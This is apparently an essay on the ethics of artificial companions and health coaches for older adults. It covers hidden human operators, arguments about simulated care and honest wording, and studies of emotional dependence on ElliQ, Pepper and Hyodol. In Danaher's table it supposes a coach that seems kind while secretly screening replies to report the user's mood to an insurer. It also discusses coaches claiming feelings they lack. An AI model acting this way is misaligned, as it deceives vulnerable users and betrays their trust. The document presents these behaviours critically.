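The operators of a commercial product can stay hidden for years, whereas a research session ends after an hour or so. *Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults* (Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) examines care.coach, an animated dog or cat on a tablet that costs about $400 a month. The pet reminds people to take their medicine, plays music, and says things like "I love you". Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines watch and listen through the tablet and type the pet's words. They work in shifts around the clock, but the user always sees the same animal.

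On its website, care.coach tells customers that the pet is "operated by trained human Health Advocates", but users may be told less. When Portacolone asked about this at a seminar in 2018, the developer said that the pet introduces itself as "an avatar powered by a team of professionals" and that a sticker on the tablet mentions audio and video streaming. He added that the disclosure was "slightly vague" on purpose, so that caregivers could decide how to explain the pet.

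Caregivers can be vague as well. A provider who introduced the pet to patients, most of whom had cognitive impairment and lived alone, said staff briefly mention a person there to talk at any time. They say little about this to anxious patients, because hearing that someone is watching "24/7" would make them more anxious. The reason is considerate, but the patients would be anxious about something true. Since the developer relies on caregivers to explain the arrangement and they omit most of it, it's quite possible that nobody ever explains it plainly to the user.

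The service does seem to help. The two providers whom Portacolone interviewed said it helped people with bills and phone calls and calmed them at night. Portacolone and colleagues still conclude that the ethical problems outweigh the benefits, partly because people behave differently around a pet or a screen than around a stranger, and may undress or discuss their money in front of it. The EMPATHIC team could argue that telling participants would have ruined the study, but a company can't argue that about a service it already sells as human.

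### Machines, or whoever is listening?

A rule that only required machines to identify themselves would not cover the pet on the tablet, since no machine is posing as a person. But the argument from consent applies equally, because someone deciding whether to have the tablet in the bedroom would surely want to know that people can watch them through it. Some people would also rather talk to a machine, like the man in Cao's interviews who found ChatGPT easier to confide in. Hiding a human's involvement from them would disregard their preference as much as hiding a machine's from someone who wanted a nurse.

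People who unknowingly talk to a machine miss out on human attention, which is a different harm from unknowingly talking to a human and receiving attention they did not agree to. The argument about trust in nurses applies mainly to hidden machines, because hidden people do little to undermine that trust. Accountability matters in both cases, because a user who thinks a pet is automatic won't know there is a person whose conduct they could complain about.

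It therefore makes more sense to require services to disclose who or what is replying and whether anyone else reads the conversation. The second requirement covers the common case in which a service discloses that its coach is fully automatic, but employees regularly read the conversations. Users are not deceived about who is replying, but they may wrongly assume that no person sees what they write.

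Such a duty could become far too broad, because an engineer at almost any online service could open a stored conversation if something broke. A notice that listed every possibility would be too long for anyone to read. It seems reasonable to limit the duty to disclosing people who routinely watch, listen or read, and to cover rare access in the privacy policy.

Telling users might even help care.coach. Given the label effect, a user who learned that a person was speaking through the dog might value its kindness more, though perhaps confide in it less. The company could tell users in one sentence: "People who work for us can see and hear you through this tablet, and they type what the dog says."

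## Is simulated care wrong even when users know it is simulated?

Suppose a widow of 78 has a health coach on her tablet. She knows that it is a program and that no person writes its messages or reads hers. After she misses three walks, the coach writes "I'm worried about you", and she feels a little better. The company has met its duty to tell her that the coach is artificial, but some philosophers would still think the company had done something wrong.

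### The argument from false belief

The best-known argument for that view comes from Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher and Linda Sparrow an aged-care consultant. They were writing about robots as companions for older people, but their argument applies to any machine that makes someone feel cared for:

1. Machines can't care about anyone, at least for the foreseeable future.
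2. So people who feel cared for by a machine have a false belief about it, whether or not they are conscious of it.
3. People want to be cared for, not just to believe that they are.
4. So the pleasant feeling doesn't give them what they want, and it isn't a real benefit.
5. Deceiving people to produce that feeling harms them and treats them as objects to manipulate, even if the aim is to make them happy.

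The third step draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that could give you a completely convincing experience of a better life than your own. Sparrow and Sparrow think most people would refuse to live in it because they want actual friends, not just the experience of having them.

Disclosure removes at least part of the second step. If the widow knows that the program feels nothing and its message comforts her anyway, her comfort doesn't depend on a mistake. But knowing that the coach is an AI isn't enough. Everyone in the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, and most of those who were told that the chatbot cared about them believed it.

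Sparrow and Sparrow would add that the false belief may be unconscious. Some of Laura's users in Boston seem to fit this. Bickmore and colleagues quote one who said "she sound like she like me", and another who went away for a weekend and felt bad about Laura, "stuck in that box". But people cry at films without believing that anyone has died. If every such reaction counts as a delusion, so does much of the pleasure of reading novels, and it is no longer clear why delusion is so bad. It seems more sensible to judge delusion by what people do. Someone who feels a pang about leaving Laura but goes away anyway probably isn't deluded, though someone who cancels the trip might be.

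Sparrow and Sparrow expected that people who understand exactly what the machine is would find it amusing but gain no significant or lasting improvement in wellbeing. They compared the pleasure to having an interesting view from a window. This is an empirical prediction, and the evidence so far doesn't refute it. Kirk's friendlier chatbots had no measurable effect on emotional health after four weeks, and the psychological benefit that Qin and colleagues found was smaller in more recent studies. Still, even a small pleasure is worth having if nobody has to give up anything important for it.

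### What the coach replaces

Sparrow and Sparrow also argue that robots might deprive older people of human company. This argument does not depend on false beliefs, so disclosure can't answer it. They point out that wages made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, and predict that managers will use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers intended. For many frail people, the person who washes them or cleans their room is their only regular company. Older Australians who lived alone already spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves.

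Sparrow and Sparrow think people would lose recognition as well as company. When a woman asks a cleaner to leave her chair by the window and the cleaner does so, another person has taken her wishes seriously. A robot could put the chair in the same place, but it couldn't give her that recognition. They conclude that using machines where people need affection shows "a gross lack of respect for older persons".

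How far this applies to a health coach depends on what the coach replaces. Suppose a nurse phones each patient for ten minutes a week, and the clinic replaces her with a program that talks to them for five minutes a day. Patients now get 35 minutes of conversation a week instead of 10, but they lose their only regular contact with a person at the clinic. If nobody phoned them before, they lose no human contact. The same coach could therefore leave one patient worse off and another better off, even if both are told that it is artificial.

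In the trial by King and colleagues, users of a virtual adviser increased their walking at least as much as people with human advisers. A clinic that counted only steps might therefore be tempted to replace the nurse with a virtual adviser.

Despite their strong language, Sparrow and Sparrow don't rule out every machine in care. They propose a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question robotics researchers and their critics before voting. The options would have to include realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from a human carer, because a choice between a robot and nothing would be misleading. They expect older people to reject most of the proposed robots. But an artificial health coach would pass their test if people who understood it and had realistic alternatives still chose it.

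### Deception that nobody intended

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue that deception depends on what people end up believing, not on what anyone intended. On this view, it is no defence for the company to say that it never meant anyone to think the coach cared. The viceroy butterfly deceives birds without intending to, because it looks like the inedible monarch. Similarly, some people with dementia believe that a doll made as a children's toy is a real baby, and give up their own bed so that it can sleep well.

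The Sharkeys' definition is much broader than the one they attribute to Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who count a robot as deceptive only if its design intentionally makes people think it is a real human or animal. Hardly any openly artificial coach would be deceptive by that standard, but under the Sharkeys' definition a coach deceives anyone who comes to believe that it cares about them.

However, Sharkey and Sharkey think deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, not in every case. They describe two groups of harms. Some come from believing that a machine cares. An older person might neglect friends or confide things she wouldn't want a company to know, and her family might visit less because she seems to have a companion. Other harms come from overestimating what the machine understands. The widow might assume that a coach that expresses worry about her missed walks would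 also notice if she were seriously ill.

On this view, disclosure is useful only if it prevents harm, and the Sharkeys doubt that constant reminders would. One proposal would make robots continually tell users that they are only machines without emotions. The Sharkeys argue that this might not stop people from becoming attached and could spoil the comfort that some people get from a robot pet. They would prefer to make manufacturers provide evidence that a product is safe and beneficial before selling it for use with vulnerable people, as drug companies must.

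This test is hard to apply without agreeing on what counts as harm. Suppose the widow keeps her friends, stays healthy, loses no money, and dies at 90 still convinced that her coach loved her. Going by their own list of harms, the Sharkeys would have little reason to object. Sparrow and Sparrow would say that she was worse off than she thought, because she wanted someone to love her and the coach didn't. They could all agree on every fact about her life and still disagree about whether anyone had harmed her.

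### Three ways to mislead with one sentence

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. In external state deception, the machine gives a false impression of something in the outside world. In superficial state deception, it signals a feeling or capacity that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has. The coach's message to the widow, "I'm worried about you", could involve any of them:

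| Kind of deception | How the message could mislead her | Would it help to tell her that the coach is a program without feelings? |
|---|---|---|
| External state | It suggests that her health is getting worse, but her records show nothing unusual. | No |
| Superficial state | It suggests that the program feels concern. | Yes, if she understands and remembers |
| Hidden state | It seems to be a kind remark, but the program is screening her reply for signs of depression to report to an insurer. | No |

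Critics of simulated care usually object to the superficial kind of deception, but Danaher argues that this isn't best thought of as deception. He relies on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. We can't observe anyone's feelings directly, so we have to judge people's inner lives by how they act, and he thinks we should judge machines the same way. On this view, if a machine consistently acted just as a worried person does, we would have as much reason to believe it was worried as we have to believe a person is.

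One objection is that we know more about a coach than how it behaves. The WhatsApp coach, for instance, uses a weighted random draw to choose which type of sympathy to express. If a friend rolled dice to decide whether to sound sorry, most people would doubt that he was sorry, however convincing he sounded.

Many coaches might also fail the behavioural test. A worried friend would ring the widow the next day, perhaps speak to her daughter, and be relieved to hear that the widow was well. If a coach writes "I'm worried about you" on Tuesday and sends its usual cheerful tip on Wednesday, it hasn't acted as a worried friend would. So even people who accept ethical behaviourism may have reason to object to the message.

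Danaher considers hidden state deception a form of betrayal, and the example supports him. The widow might not mind much being told that her coach wasn't really worried, but she would probably mind a great deal if she learned that an insurer was receiving reports about her mood.

### How Laura's designers replied

Bickmore and colleagues answered several of these criticisms in their 2005 report on the Boston trial. They said Laura's users weren't deceived, since the program told them she was "just a computer character with limited capabilities". Apart from moments of forgetting, users placed her somewhere between a machine and a person. This is a good answer to the charge of identity deception. But several users said they felt Laura liked and cared about them, and reminding them that she was a computer character didn't directly correct that impression.

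Some critics thought a program without human qualities would work just as well. Bickmore and colleagues replied that people judge the personality and attitude behind any message in ordinary language, even a short text, so any program that uses conversation to help people will seem somewhat human. That may be true, but a designer can still choose what the program claims about itself. It can say, for example, "You walked on four days this week" without mentioning anyone's feelings.

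They also defended using a program to change people's behaviour. In their view, this respects users' autonomy if people are free not to use the program and to ignore its advice, if it mainly provides information, and if it uses appropriate persuasion only when someone is clearly making an unhealthy decision. The last condition is the hardest to apply to "I'm worried about you". Most people don't like to worry others, so the message puts pressure on them. If the widow goes for a walk to stop the coach worrying, she is acting on a worry that doesn't exist. One of Li's participants was afraid that the bot would be angry, so some people do try to protect a program's feelings.

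Laura's users had to choose replies from a menu, which made the program's limits obvious. Bickmore and colleagues thought it would have been deceitful to let users speak or type freely when the program could respond in only a few ways. This point has become more relevant because a language model can respond to almost anything, so users get no such warning about what it may have misunderstood.

Finally, they argued that the results justified simulated care, at least from a utilitarian point of view, because Laura's users walked more and enjoyed the experience. But the trial didn't include a version of Laura without simulated sympathy, so its results can't justify the sympathy.

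Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, responded more broadly in a 2016 article about "doom scenarios" in elderly care. Sparrow and Sparrow had described one, a home where robots wash, feed and entertain the residents, who never have to deal with human staff. Coeckelbergh thought these scenarios were useful reminders of what matters in care. But he objected to their assumptions that deception in care is always wrong, that technology traps people in a "virtual" world cut off from the real one, and that future generations of older people will know as little about technology as earlier ones did.

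The last objection has become stronger with time. Someone who turned 70 in 2026 was about 40 when the web became popular, and is less likely to find a talking program mysterious than the older people who tested Laura in Boston. But experience with computers doesn't fully protect people. Several of the chatbot users whom Cao and colleagues interviewed knew that the chatbot's empathy was programmed and still told it more because of that empathy.

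### Joining in the fiction

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares technological illusions to magic shows. He argues that designers, machines and users create the illusion together, just as a magician needs an audience that goes along with the trick. Someone who enjoys a card trick knows that the card hasn't vanished, and the magician hasn't wronged them. On this view, the widow may know that the coach isn't worried and choose to enjoy the message anyway.

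In *Granny and the robots* (2012), the Sharkeys suggested that older people might interact with robot pets through a "willing suspension of disbelief", as readers do with fiction. They also suggested that it "oversimplifies the issue" to claim that such robots work only by deception. They cite a study in which researchers showed children how two robots worked, and the children still thought the robots could be their friends. This suggests that people can understand how a machine works and still respond to it socially, although children may be more willing to do so than adults.

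Lazar, Thompson and colleagues held eight focus groups for *Rethinking the Design of Robotic Pets for Older Adults* (2016). The 41 participants were aged 61 to 92 (average age 77), and most had owned pets. They drew their ideal robotic pet, then passed around six toy robots, including a soft seal and a koala. Some cuddled the toys and talked to them.

Several participants said they could have a relationship with such a robot if they chose to. One compared it to feeling that Star Trek characters were almost family while knowing they were actors with scripts. "What's real is really up to me", the participant said. Another thought a robot could be an emotionally responsive companion only if "you accepted the fiction".

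Others were appalled. One said that a relationship with these things "sounds like psychosis" and that a robot was no more human than a box of cookies. Another said that a robot could be programmed to act as if it cared when someone was crying, but "It's just bullshit and you know it". For this person, knowing that the care was simulated made it worthless.

Lazar and colleagues conclude that older people see themselves as able to decide whether to believe in the fiction, and some focus group participants did describe that choice clearly. But the participants were discussing pets they might have, not a coach they had used for months, and Lazar and colleagues caution that the question is more complex for people who are isolated or have cognitive impairments. Laura's users had more time to get used to her. One told Bickmore and colleagues that at first she was aware each evening of talking to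 something that wasn't human, but that after three or four nights "that thought wasn't even in my mind anymore", which sounds more like habit than a decision to believe.

A health coach also differs from a film or a magic show because it mixes fiction with advice that users are expected to act on. The widow may read "I'm worried about you" and "your blood pressure is high" in the same message. She has to treat the first as make-believe and the second as a reason to see a doctor. Taking both literally may mislead her about the coach's feelings, but if she dismisses both as make-believe, she may ignore a real warning.

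The fiction view therefore works best when users can choose the fiction and leave it easily. A company could offer a plain version and a more expressive one, and let people switch between them. People who find simulated sympathy insulting could avoid it, and those who enjoy it would have agreed to it. But that agreement would cover only the pretence about feelings, so it wouldn't excuse sales messages or hidden screening.

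### Does care need feeling, or cost?

Some psychologists defend simulated empathy. *In Praise of Empathic AI* (2024), by Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom, focuses mainly on how it makes the recipient feel. The paper points out that human empathy is in short supply. People often avoid empathising because it takes effort, they empathise more readily with people like themselves, and professionals who do it all day can burn out. A program doesn't get tired, and it can be as patient with its thousandth user as with its first. The paper acknowledges serious risks but argues that simulated empathy could improve people's lives.

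Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued in 2023 that AI would never convey the essence of human empathy. She thinks empathy is valuable partly because it requires giving something up. If the widow's daughter spends half an hour of a busy evening listening to her, she shows that her mother matters more to her than whatever else she could have done. A program that gives everyone unlimited attention can't show the widow that she matters more than anyone else. On this view, the program's sympathy means less because of the tirelessness that Inzlicht and his co-authors praise.

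Effort can't be the whole explanation, though. A kind nurse might find it easy to comfort patients, and few of them would value her kindness more if it exhausted her. Some people may even prefer help that takes no effort from anyone, because they hate feeling like a burden. The daughter and the nurse have each noticed a particular person and want things to go well for that person. Perhaps effort matters mostly as evidence of this attention and goodwill.

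*In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2022), by the psychiatrist and bioethicist Jodi Halpern and the philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather, makes the more practical argument that empathy in medicine requires emotion, which AI lacks. In Halpern's account, a doctor's feelings help direct the doctor's attention. A doctor moved by a patient's fear may become curious about exactly what the patient fears and ask a question that reveals something important. A program that recognises "fear" and produces a suitable reply might stop there.

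This last claim is partly about facts, so researchers could test it by giving a language model and experienced clinicians the same patients and comparing how often each discovered what was really worrying the patients. If the model did as well, feeling wouldn't be necessary for that part of care. Other factual questions are whether simulated sympathy makes people lonelier, whether its benefits last and whether clinics use it to replace staff.

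But suppose the machine's users turned out to be as healthy, happy and sociable as people with a human coach, and the machine understood them as well as a human would. If only results matter, there would be no reason to prefer the human. People who agree with Perry, or with Sparrow and Sparrow, would still think something was missing, because nobody cared about the users. No trial could settle that disagreement, because the two sides value different things.

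The answer may differ from person to person. Wenger's participants were divided over whether to hear from a human or an AI. A person who wants someone to care about her has lost something important if she gets only a program, even if she is told it is one, while a person who only wants help to walk more may have lost nothing. But a lonely person may sign up for help with walking and also hope that someone will care about her.

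### What may an honest coach say?

Suppose the widow tells the coach that she missed her walks because it was the anniversary of her husband's death. The designer could have it reply in at least three ways:

- "I feel sad for you."
- "That sounds hard."
- "You missed three walks this week. Would you like to start again on Thursday?"

The first reply makes a claim about the coach's feelings, which is false unless the coach has them. A notice elsewhere in the app that the coach is a program only contradicts that claim. The second reply is about her situation, and it can be true whether or not the program feels sadness, because an anniversary like that is usually hard. The third is also true, but it ignores the most important thing she said.

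No one appears to have compared these three kinds of reply in a health coach over several months, but shorter experiments give some idea of what a designer would lose by avoiding the first. In *Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (2018), Bingjie Liu and S. Shyam Sundar tested a chatbot that gave advice about a sensitive medical problem. In one experiment 158 people read a conversation with the chatbot, and in another 88 people talked to it. They compared unemotional advice with advice that also expressed sympathy, understanding or shared feeling. People preferred sympathy and empathy to unemotional advice, especially if they had doubted beforehand that machines could have such social abilities.

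That result counts against the argument from false belief. If sympathy worked only by convincing people that the machine had feelings, we would expect sceptics to respond to it least. The result fits the fiction view better, though people may also respond to kind words out of habit, without believing that the machine cares or deciding to pretend that it does.

This doesn't mean that a coach should claim to have feelings. Given Rubin's results on which replies the AI label damages most, "I feel sad for you" is likely to lose more of its appeal than "That sounds hard" when users know the coach is artificial. A designer may therefore give up very little by choosing the more honest reply.

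Users might lose little from a plain reply when the subject is only a missed walk. Li's thirteen participants rated the coach instructed to avoid empathy almost as empathetic as the warmest version. But they were mostly talking about exercise, and a user who mentions a bereavement probably expects some acknowledgement.

"That sounds hard" can be dishonest. If the coach sends it after every missed walk, including one skipped for a favourite television programme, it doesn't reflect anything the user said. The reply should depend on the content of her message and ideally mention the anniversary. The coach's face and voice matter too. An animated coach that says "That sounds hard" with tears in its eyes is still signalling sadness, so a designer who removes the claim to feel sad from the text should also remove it from the animation.

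Some phrases are harder to classify. Laura's "I'm sorry to hear that" is literally a claim about her feelings, but many people treat it as a courtesy, like "Dear" in a letter from the bank. It seems harmless for users who take it that way. A careful designer can leave it out without losing much, and should certainly avoid "I missed you", which isn't a conventional courtesy.

When there is something to worry about, the coach could also replace "I'm worried about you" with a more specific message, such as "You've walked half as far as usual this week, and you told me yesterday that you felt dizzy. Please phone your doctor today." This gives the user a reason for concern that she can check, tells her what to do, and is harder to mistake for a pleasantry.

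A user may ask the coach whether it cares about her. It could reply, "I'm a program, and there's no good evidence that I have feelings. I'm set up to notice when you stop walking, and your nurse, Anna, reads a summary every Monday." The coach should mention Anna only if she does read the summaries. If she does, the user learns of a person who may be worried about her.

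## Do older users become emotionally dependent on artificial coaches?

The widow who enjoys her coach's messages may come to need them, even if she is told that the coach is a program. ElliQ, a talking robot that looks a little like a table lamp, jokes with its elderly users in New York State about being a robot. Some of them still consider it their best friend, according to WAMC (2023), a public radio station in Albany.

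Having a close friend isn't usually a problem, so fondness for an artificial coach doesn't by itself indicate dependence. Most research on older people and artificial companions measures how much users like the machine or how lonely they feel, and neither measure shows whether they could do without it.

### Attachment, reliance and dependence

Attachment is a lasting feeling of affection. The widow is attached to her coach if she looks forward to its messages and would miss them. She relies on it practically if she needs it to get something done, such as taking her blood pressure tablets at eight. People can rely on a coach without feeling anything for it, as most of us rely on an alarm clock. She is emotionally dependent if her attachment is so strong that losing the coach would distress her, or that it displaces human contact or overrides her own judgement.

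To find out whether losing the coach causes distress, researchers would have to take it away from consenting users for a while and measure their mood and sleep before and after. Asking users whether they would miss it is much weaker evidence, because it is easy to say yes. Some sadness would be normal. People also grieve when a dog dies, and that doesn't mean they were wrong to own one. Only severe or long-lasting distress would suggest that the attachment had done harm.

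Displaced human contact is easier to measure, since researchers can count phone calls and visits. But they need a comparison group, because an 80-year-old who sees fewer people than last year may just find it harder to get out. The best evidence about judgement would be a case in which the coach's advice conflicted with something the user knew, such as whether she takes her usual walk at the coach's suggestion when her knee is swollen. Palmier and colleagues have this danger in mind when they warn that a coach can become "a new source of authority", and they recommend checking regularly how much users trust it.

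Heavy use alone doesn't establish emotional dependence. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, propose to measure users' "trust" by how often, how regularly and how deeply they talk to ElliQ. Someone who talks to it thirty times a day may trust it, but may also be bored or unable to stop.

### How dependence could develop

Dependence on a coach could plausibly build up like this:

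1. The widow is lonely, so a kind reply means more to her than it would to someone with a full house.
2. The coach always answers. At three in the morning her daughter is asleep, but the coach is available.
3. It stores what she tells it. By spring it can refer to her husband by name and ask about her bad hip, while a new acquaintance would have to learn all this from the beginning.
4. It approves of almost everything she does. Her daughter argues with her about whether she should still be driving, and the coach doesn't.
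5. Talking to people starts to seem like hard work by comparison. She phones them less, they phone her less, and her growing loneliness makes the coach's replies more valuable still.

Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives a similar explanation in Yang (2026), *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*. Wang thinks older people and children become attached more easily because AI is always available, endlessly patient and "unfailingly compliant". The article gives no figures to support this comparison with other ages, but it describes a 78-year-old retired teacher, Chen Xiulan, who likes that her smart speaker never gets impatient when her poor memory makes her repeat a question. Her practical reliance on AI seems to have grown along with the companionship, as she also asks the AI assistant on her phone whether she can take cold medicine with her blood pressure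 tablets.

The last step, emotional dependence, is the most worrying, and the evidence for it comes mainly from adults in general. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, nearly a thousand adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier by the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but largely let them choose how much to use it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The same doubt applies to a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users. According to Yang, the study linked long-term use to anxiety and depression, even though chatbots could ease loneliness.

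People become dependent on a coach only if it stays interesting, and users can lose interest. Laura's older users talked to her less over time, and Kirk's friendlier chatbots also became less appealing.

A company that sells subscriptions has a reason to strengthen steps two, three and four. Of these, memory may do most to keep customers, because a user who switches to a competitor's product has to explain her life to it from the beginning. But memory and constant availability also make a coach better at its job, which includes remembering a user's bad hip. Unfailing approval is harder to defend, since a health coach sometimes has to tell people things they don't want to hear. Lines that make the user feel needed are also harder to defend. Hyodol, a talking doll for older people in South Korea, can detect the door opening and greet its owner with "I've been waiting for you". An owner who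 even slightly believes this may feel bad about going out.

The company's incentives depend on who pays. New York State gives ElliQ to residents for free, and its maker, Intuition Robotics (2026), describes statewide reimbursement in Washington State as a landmark. A public agency could pay for results such as fewer missed tablets or more contact with friends. If the agency instead judges the robot by how much people use it, the maker has much the same incentive to encourage use as a company selling subscriptions.

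### Four weeks with Pepper

*Designing Ethical Social Robots* (Van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) measured older people's attachment to a robot several times over a month. The researchers recruited 17 residents of two retirement villages and analysed results from 14, aged 61 to 90 (average 76). Twice a week for four weeks, each resident spent five to eight minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot, learning about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. The conversations followed a script, and a hidden experimenter cued Pepper to continue.

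Ten of the residents met two versions of Pepper, one for the first four sessions and the other for the last four. The expressive version spoke faster and at a higher pitch when the material was happy, spoke more slowly and at a lower pitch when it was sad, and moved its head and arms to match. The neutral version did none of this. The other four residents met only the neutral version.

Residents rated nine statements adapted from research on people's attachment to products after the fourth and eighth sessions and at a final meeting without Pepper. Five residents had low attachment overall, seven medium and two high. The average did not change significantly over time (p = .61), although the researchers had expected it to rise. The ten residents who met both versions of the robot did not report significantly more attachment after the expressive one (p = .55), but they agreed more strongly than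 the other four with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". On another item, residents reported feeling less emotionally affected by the robot as the weeks went by.

Van Maris and colleagues suggest that older people may not be distressed if such a robot breaks or goes away, which seems likely for this robot and these people. But the eight sessions totalled about an hour at most, and a lecture on the statue of Zeus gives people little reason to confide in a robot. Thirteen of the residents were married or in a relationship and said they weren't lonely, so the process described above could hardly have begun. The researchers also took their first measurement two weeks in, too late to detect any attachment that had formed by then.

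The two highly attached residents are more informative than the average. Their attachment scores were about 4.1 out of 5 at the first measurement and stayed high to the end, including at the meeting without Pepper. Both had met the expressive version, but that could easily be a coincidence, since there was about a 50% chance that both would be among the ten residents who met it even if expressiveness made no difference. The two residents' trust in Pepper averaged 3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75 among residents with low attachment. This fits the fear that attached users will defer to a machine, though nobody tested whether they would follow bad advice from it.

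In interviews afterwards, four residents said they would miss Pepper, though two of them had scored low on attachment. They may have meant the novelty and company of the whole event. So even within one small study, two reasonable ways of measuring attachment gave different results for some residents.

### ElliQ and the 95% figure

ElliQ starts conversations, suggests activities, and offers health reminders, games and video calls. Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom work for Intuition Robotics, write that its makers intended it for older people and that it best suits those who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active.

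Their article reports a survey of 173 users, 80% of whom agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them. The survey excluded anyone with less than 30 days of use, and respondents had used ElliQ on more days than non-respondents. ElliQ also asked the questions itself, so users had to give their opinion of the robot to the robot. More fundamentally, dependent and contented users would be equally likely to agree with that statement about loneliness. To tell them apart, we would need to know how lonely each felt when the robot was off.

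Greg Olsen, then acting director of the New York State Office for the Aging, which funds the robots there, told WAMC that the programme had reduced loneliness by 95%. The figure is based on 107 users, some of whom had also taken part in the survey of 173. It seems much more likely to mean that 95% of these users said they felt less lonely, by an unspecified amount, than that loneliness had almost vanished. There was no comparison group, so some might have felt less lonely even without the robots.

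In the survey, 56% agreed that ElliQ helped them connect to other people, which it can do through video calls, for example. This result bears more directly on dependence, because the robot may have increased those users' contact with people. The survey can't show whether it reduced contact for any of the other 44%.

### Hyodol, the grandchild

Hyodol is a soft doll about 15 inches tall that looks like a small child. Jung and Kim, in *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care*, explain that its childlike form invites hugging and dressing, and draws users into looking after it. According to the maker, about 14,500 are in use in South Korea (Malay Mail, 2026). Newer dolls can hold conversations using ChatGPT.

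The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026) features Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone and says she prefers her doll to people. The doll sings when she is bored, reminds her to eat and take her medicine, and tells her it loves her.

The largest study of such users is Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*. It followed 278 people in rural and medically underserved parts of South Korea. Their average age was almost 81, and more than 90% lived alone. After about six months with the Hyodol doll, their average loneliness had fallen from 44.0 to 41.3 on a scale from 20 to 80, and their average depression from 6.69 to 5.05 on a 15-point scale. They also took their medication more reliably.

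These improvements may not be due to Hyodol. The study had no control group, the users also received home care visits and remote counselling, and the first survey took place in winter and the second in summer or autumn. The researchers acknowledge all of this. They did not measure dependence, although they describe users who knitted clothes for the doll or tucked it in at night.

Depression scores fell by 4.7 points among the users who started the most conversations with Hyodol, 2.2 points among those in the middle and 1.0 point among those who started the fewest. If heavy use were generally a sign of harmful dependence, we might expect heavy users to improve less. But people who were more depressed at the start had more room to improve, and may also have had more reason to talk.

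A much smaller study, *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026), found a less encouraging pattern. Lee, Baek and Park gave people a version of Hyodol with a language model for eight months in 2024 and analysed the conversations of twelve regular users. Four were older adults aged 72 to 91, four were men aged 57 to 63 who lived alone on low incomes, and four had severe disabilities.

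All three groups began with commands such as "Sing a song". By the third or fourth month, the older users were asking the doll whether it had slept well. Later they gave it nicknames and worried about its wellbeing, and by the eighth month it had become part of their daily routine. They treated it as family, and the researchers recorded the expression "I feel lonely without you".

Although that sounds like dependence, some of the older users became modestly less lonely. Loneliness stayed the same or rose among several of the middle-aged men, who talked to Hyodol the most. The heaviest user, aged 57, averaged almost twenty exchanges a day. Lee and colleagues suggest that a closer relationship with a robot can make people more aware of what they lack. It is also possible that these men turned to the doll because their lives were getting worse for other reasons. With four people in each group,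 all chosen because they kept using the doll, the study can't separate these explanations.

Better-controlled evidence is scarce. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot for two months. Those with the robot improved more than the others in loneliness, social isolation and depression. Laura's users, by contrast, ended up no less lonely than people given leaflets. But two months may be too short for people to drift away from their friends, and average loneliness could improve even if a few people did.

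### When the coach goes away

Lee and colleagues collected the dolls at the end of the eight months, but their article doesn't report how the people who had called Hyodol family coped without it. Van Maris and colleagues planned the parting more carefully, giving each resident a photograph of themselves with Pepper and an address to write to if they wanted to see the robot again. They thought it would be unethical to study attachment without offering this.

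Companies sometimes withdraw a program from everyone at once, as Woebot's maker did. In July 2026, as China introduced rules against emotional dependence on AI companions, several large Chinese platforms announced that they were suspending their customisable characters. Yang reports that these included recreations of people who had died. Measures meant to protect people from dependence can therefore take away the companions that dependent users fear losing.

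A coach can also change without disappearing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in August 2025, some users complained that they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every three or four weeks. Most updates probably go unnoticed, but an older user whose companion becomes brisker may not know why and may wonder whether she did something wrong.

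Ending a coaching service can cause practical harm even to people who never liked it. After two years of reminders from a coach, a user may have stopped keeping track of her tablets herself. An agency that lends out coaches should therefore arrange for someone to take over the reminders before it switches a coach off. It should also give users several weeks' notice and have a person phone them afterwards. Those calls would help users who were upset and provide some of the missing evidence about how many are.

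### In defence of attachment

Fortune (2023) describes a New York woman named Elicati, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She became very depressed, but with the robot ElliQ there, she said, "I have somebody to talk to". She wondered whether she "could have made it" through those months without it. When she fell, it responded to her call by phoning a neighbour and then her daughter.

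By the definition above, Elicati may well have been dependent on ElliQ, since losing it would probably have distressed her. It's hard to see why anyone should have tried to prevent this, because ElliQ helped her through a terrible winter and then connected her with people when she needed them. Attachment can also help a coach do its job. Jung and colleagues regard users' affection for Hyodol as a way to get them to eat regularly, exercise and take their medicine.

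Some users also fit the doll into their relationships with other people. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*, Lee, Yun and Park (2024) describe a married couple who argued less once they could talk to each other through Hyodol. They began walking in the park with the doll in the husband's backpack, and sat it between them on a bench.

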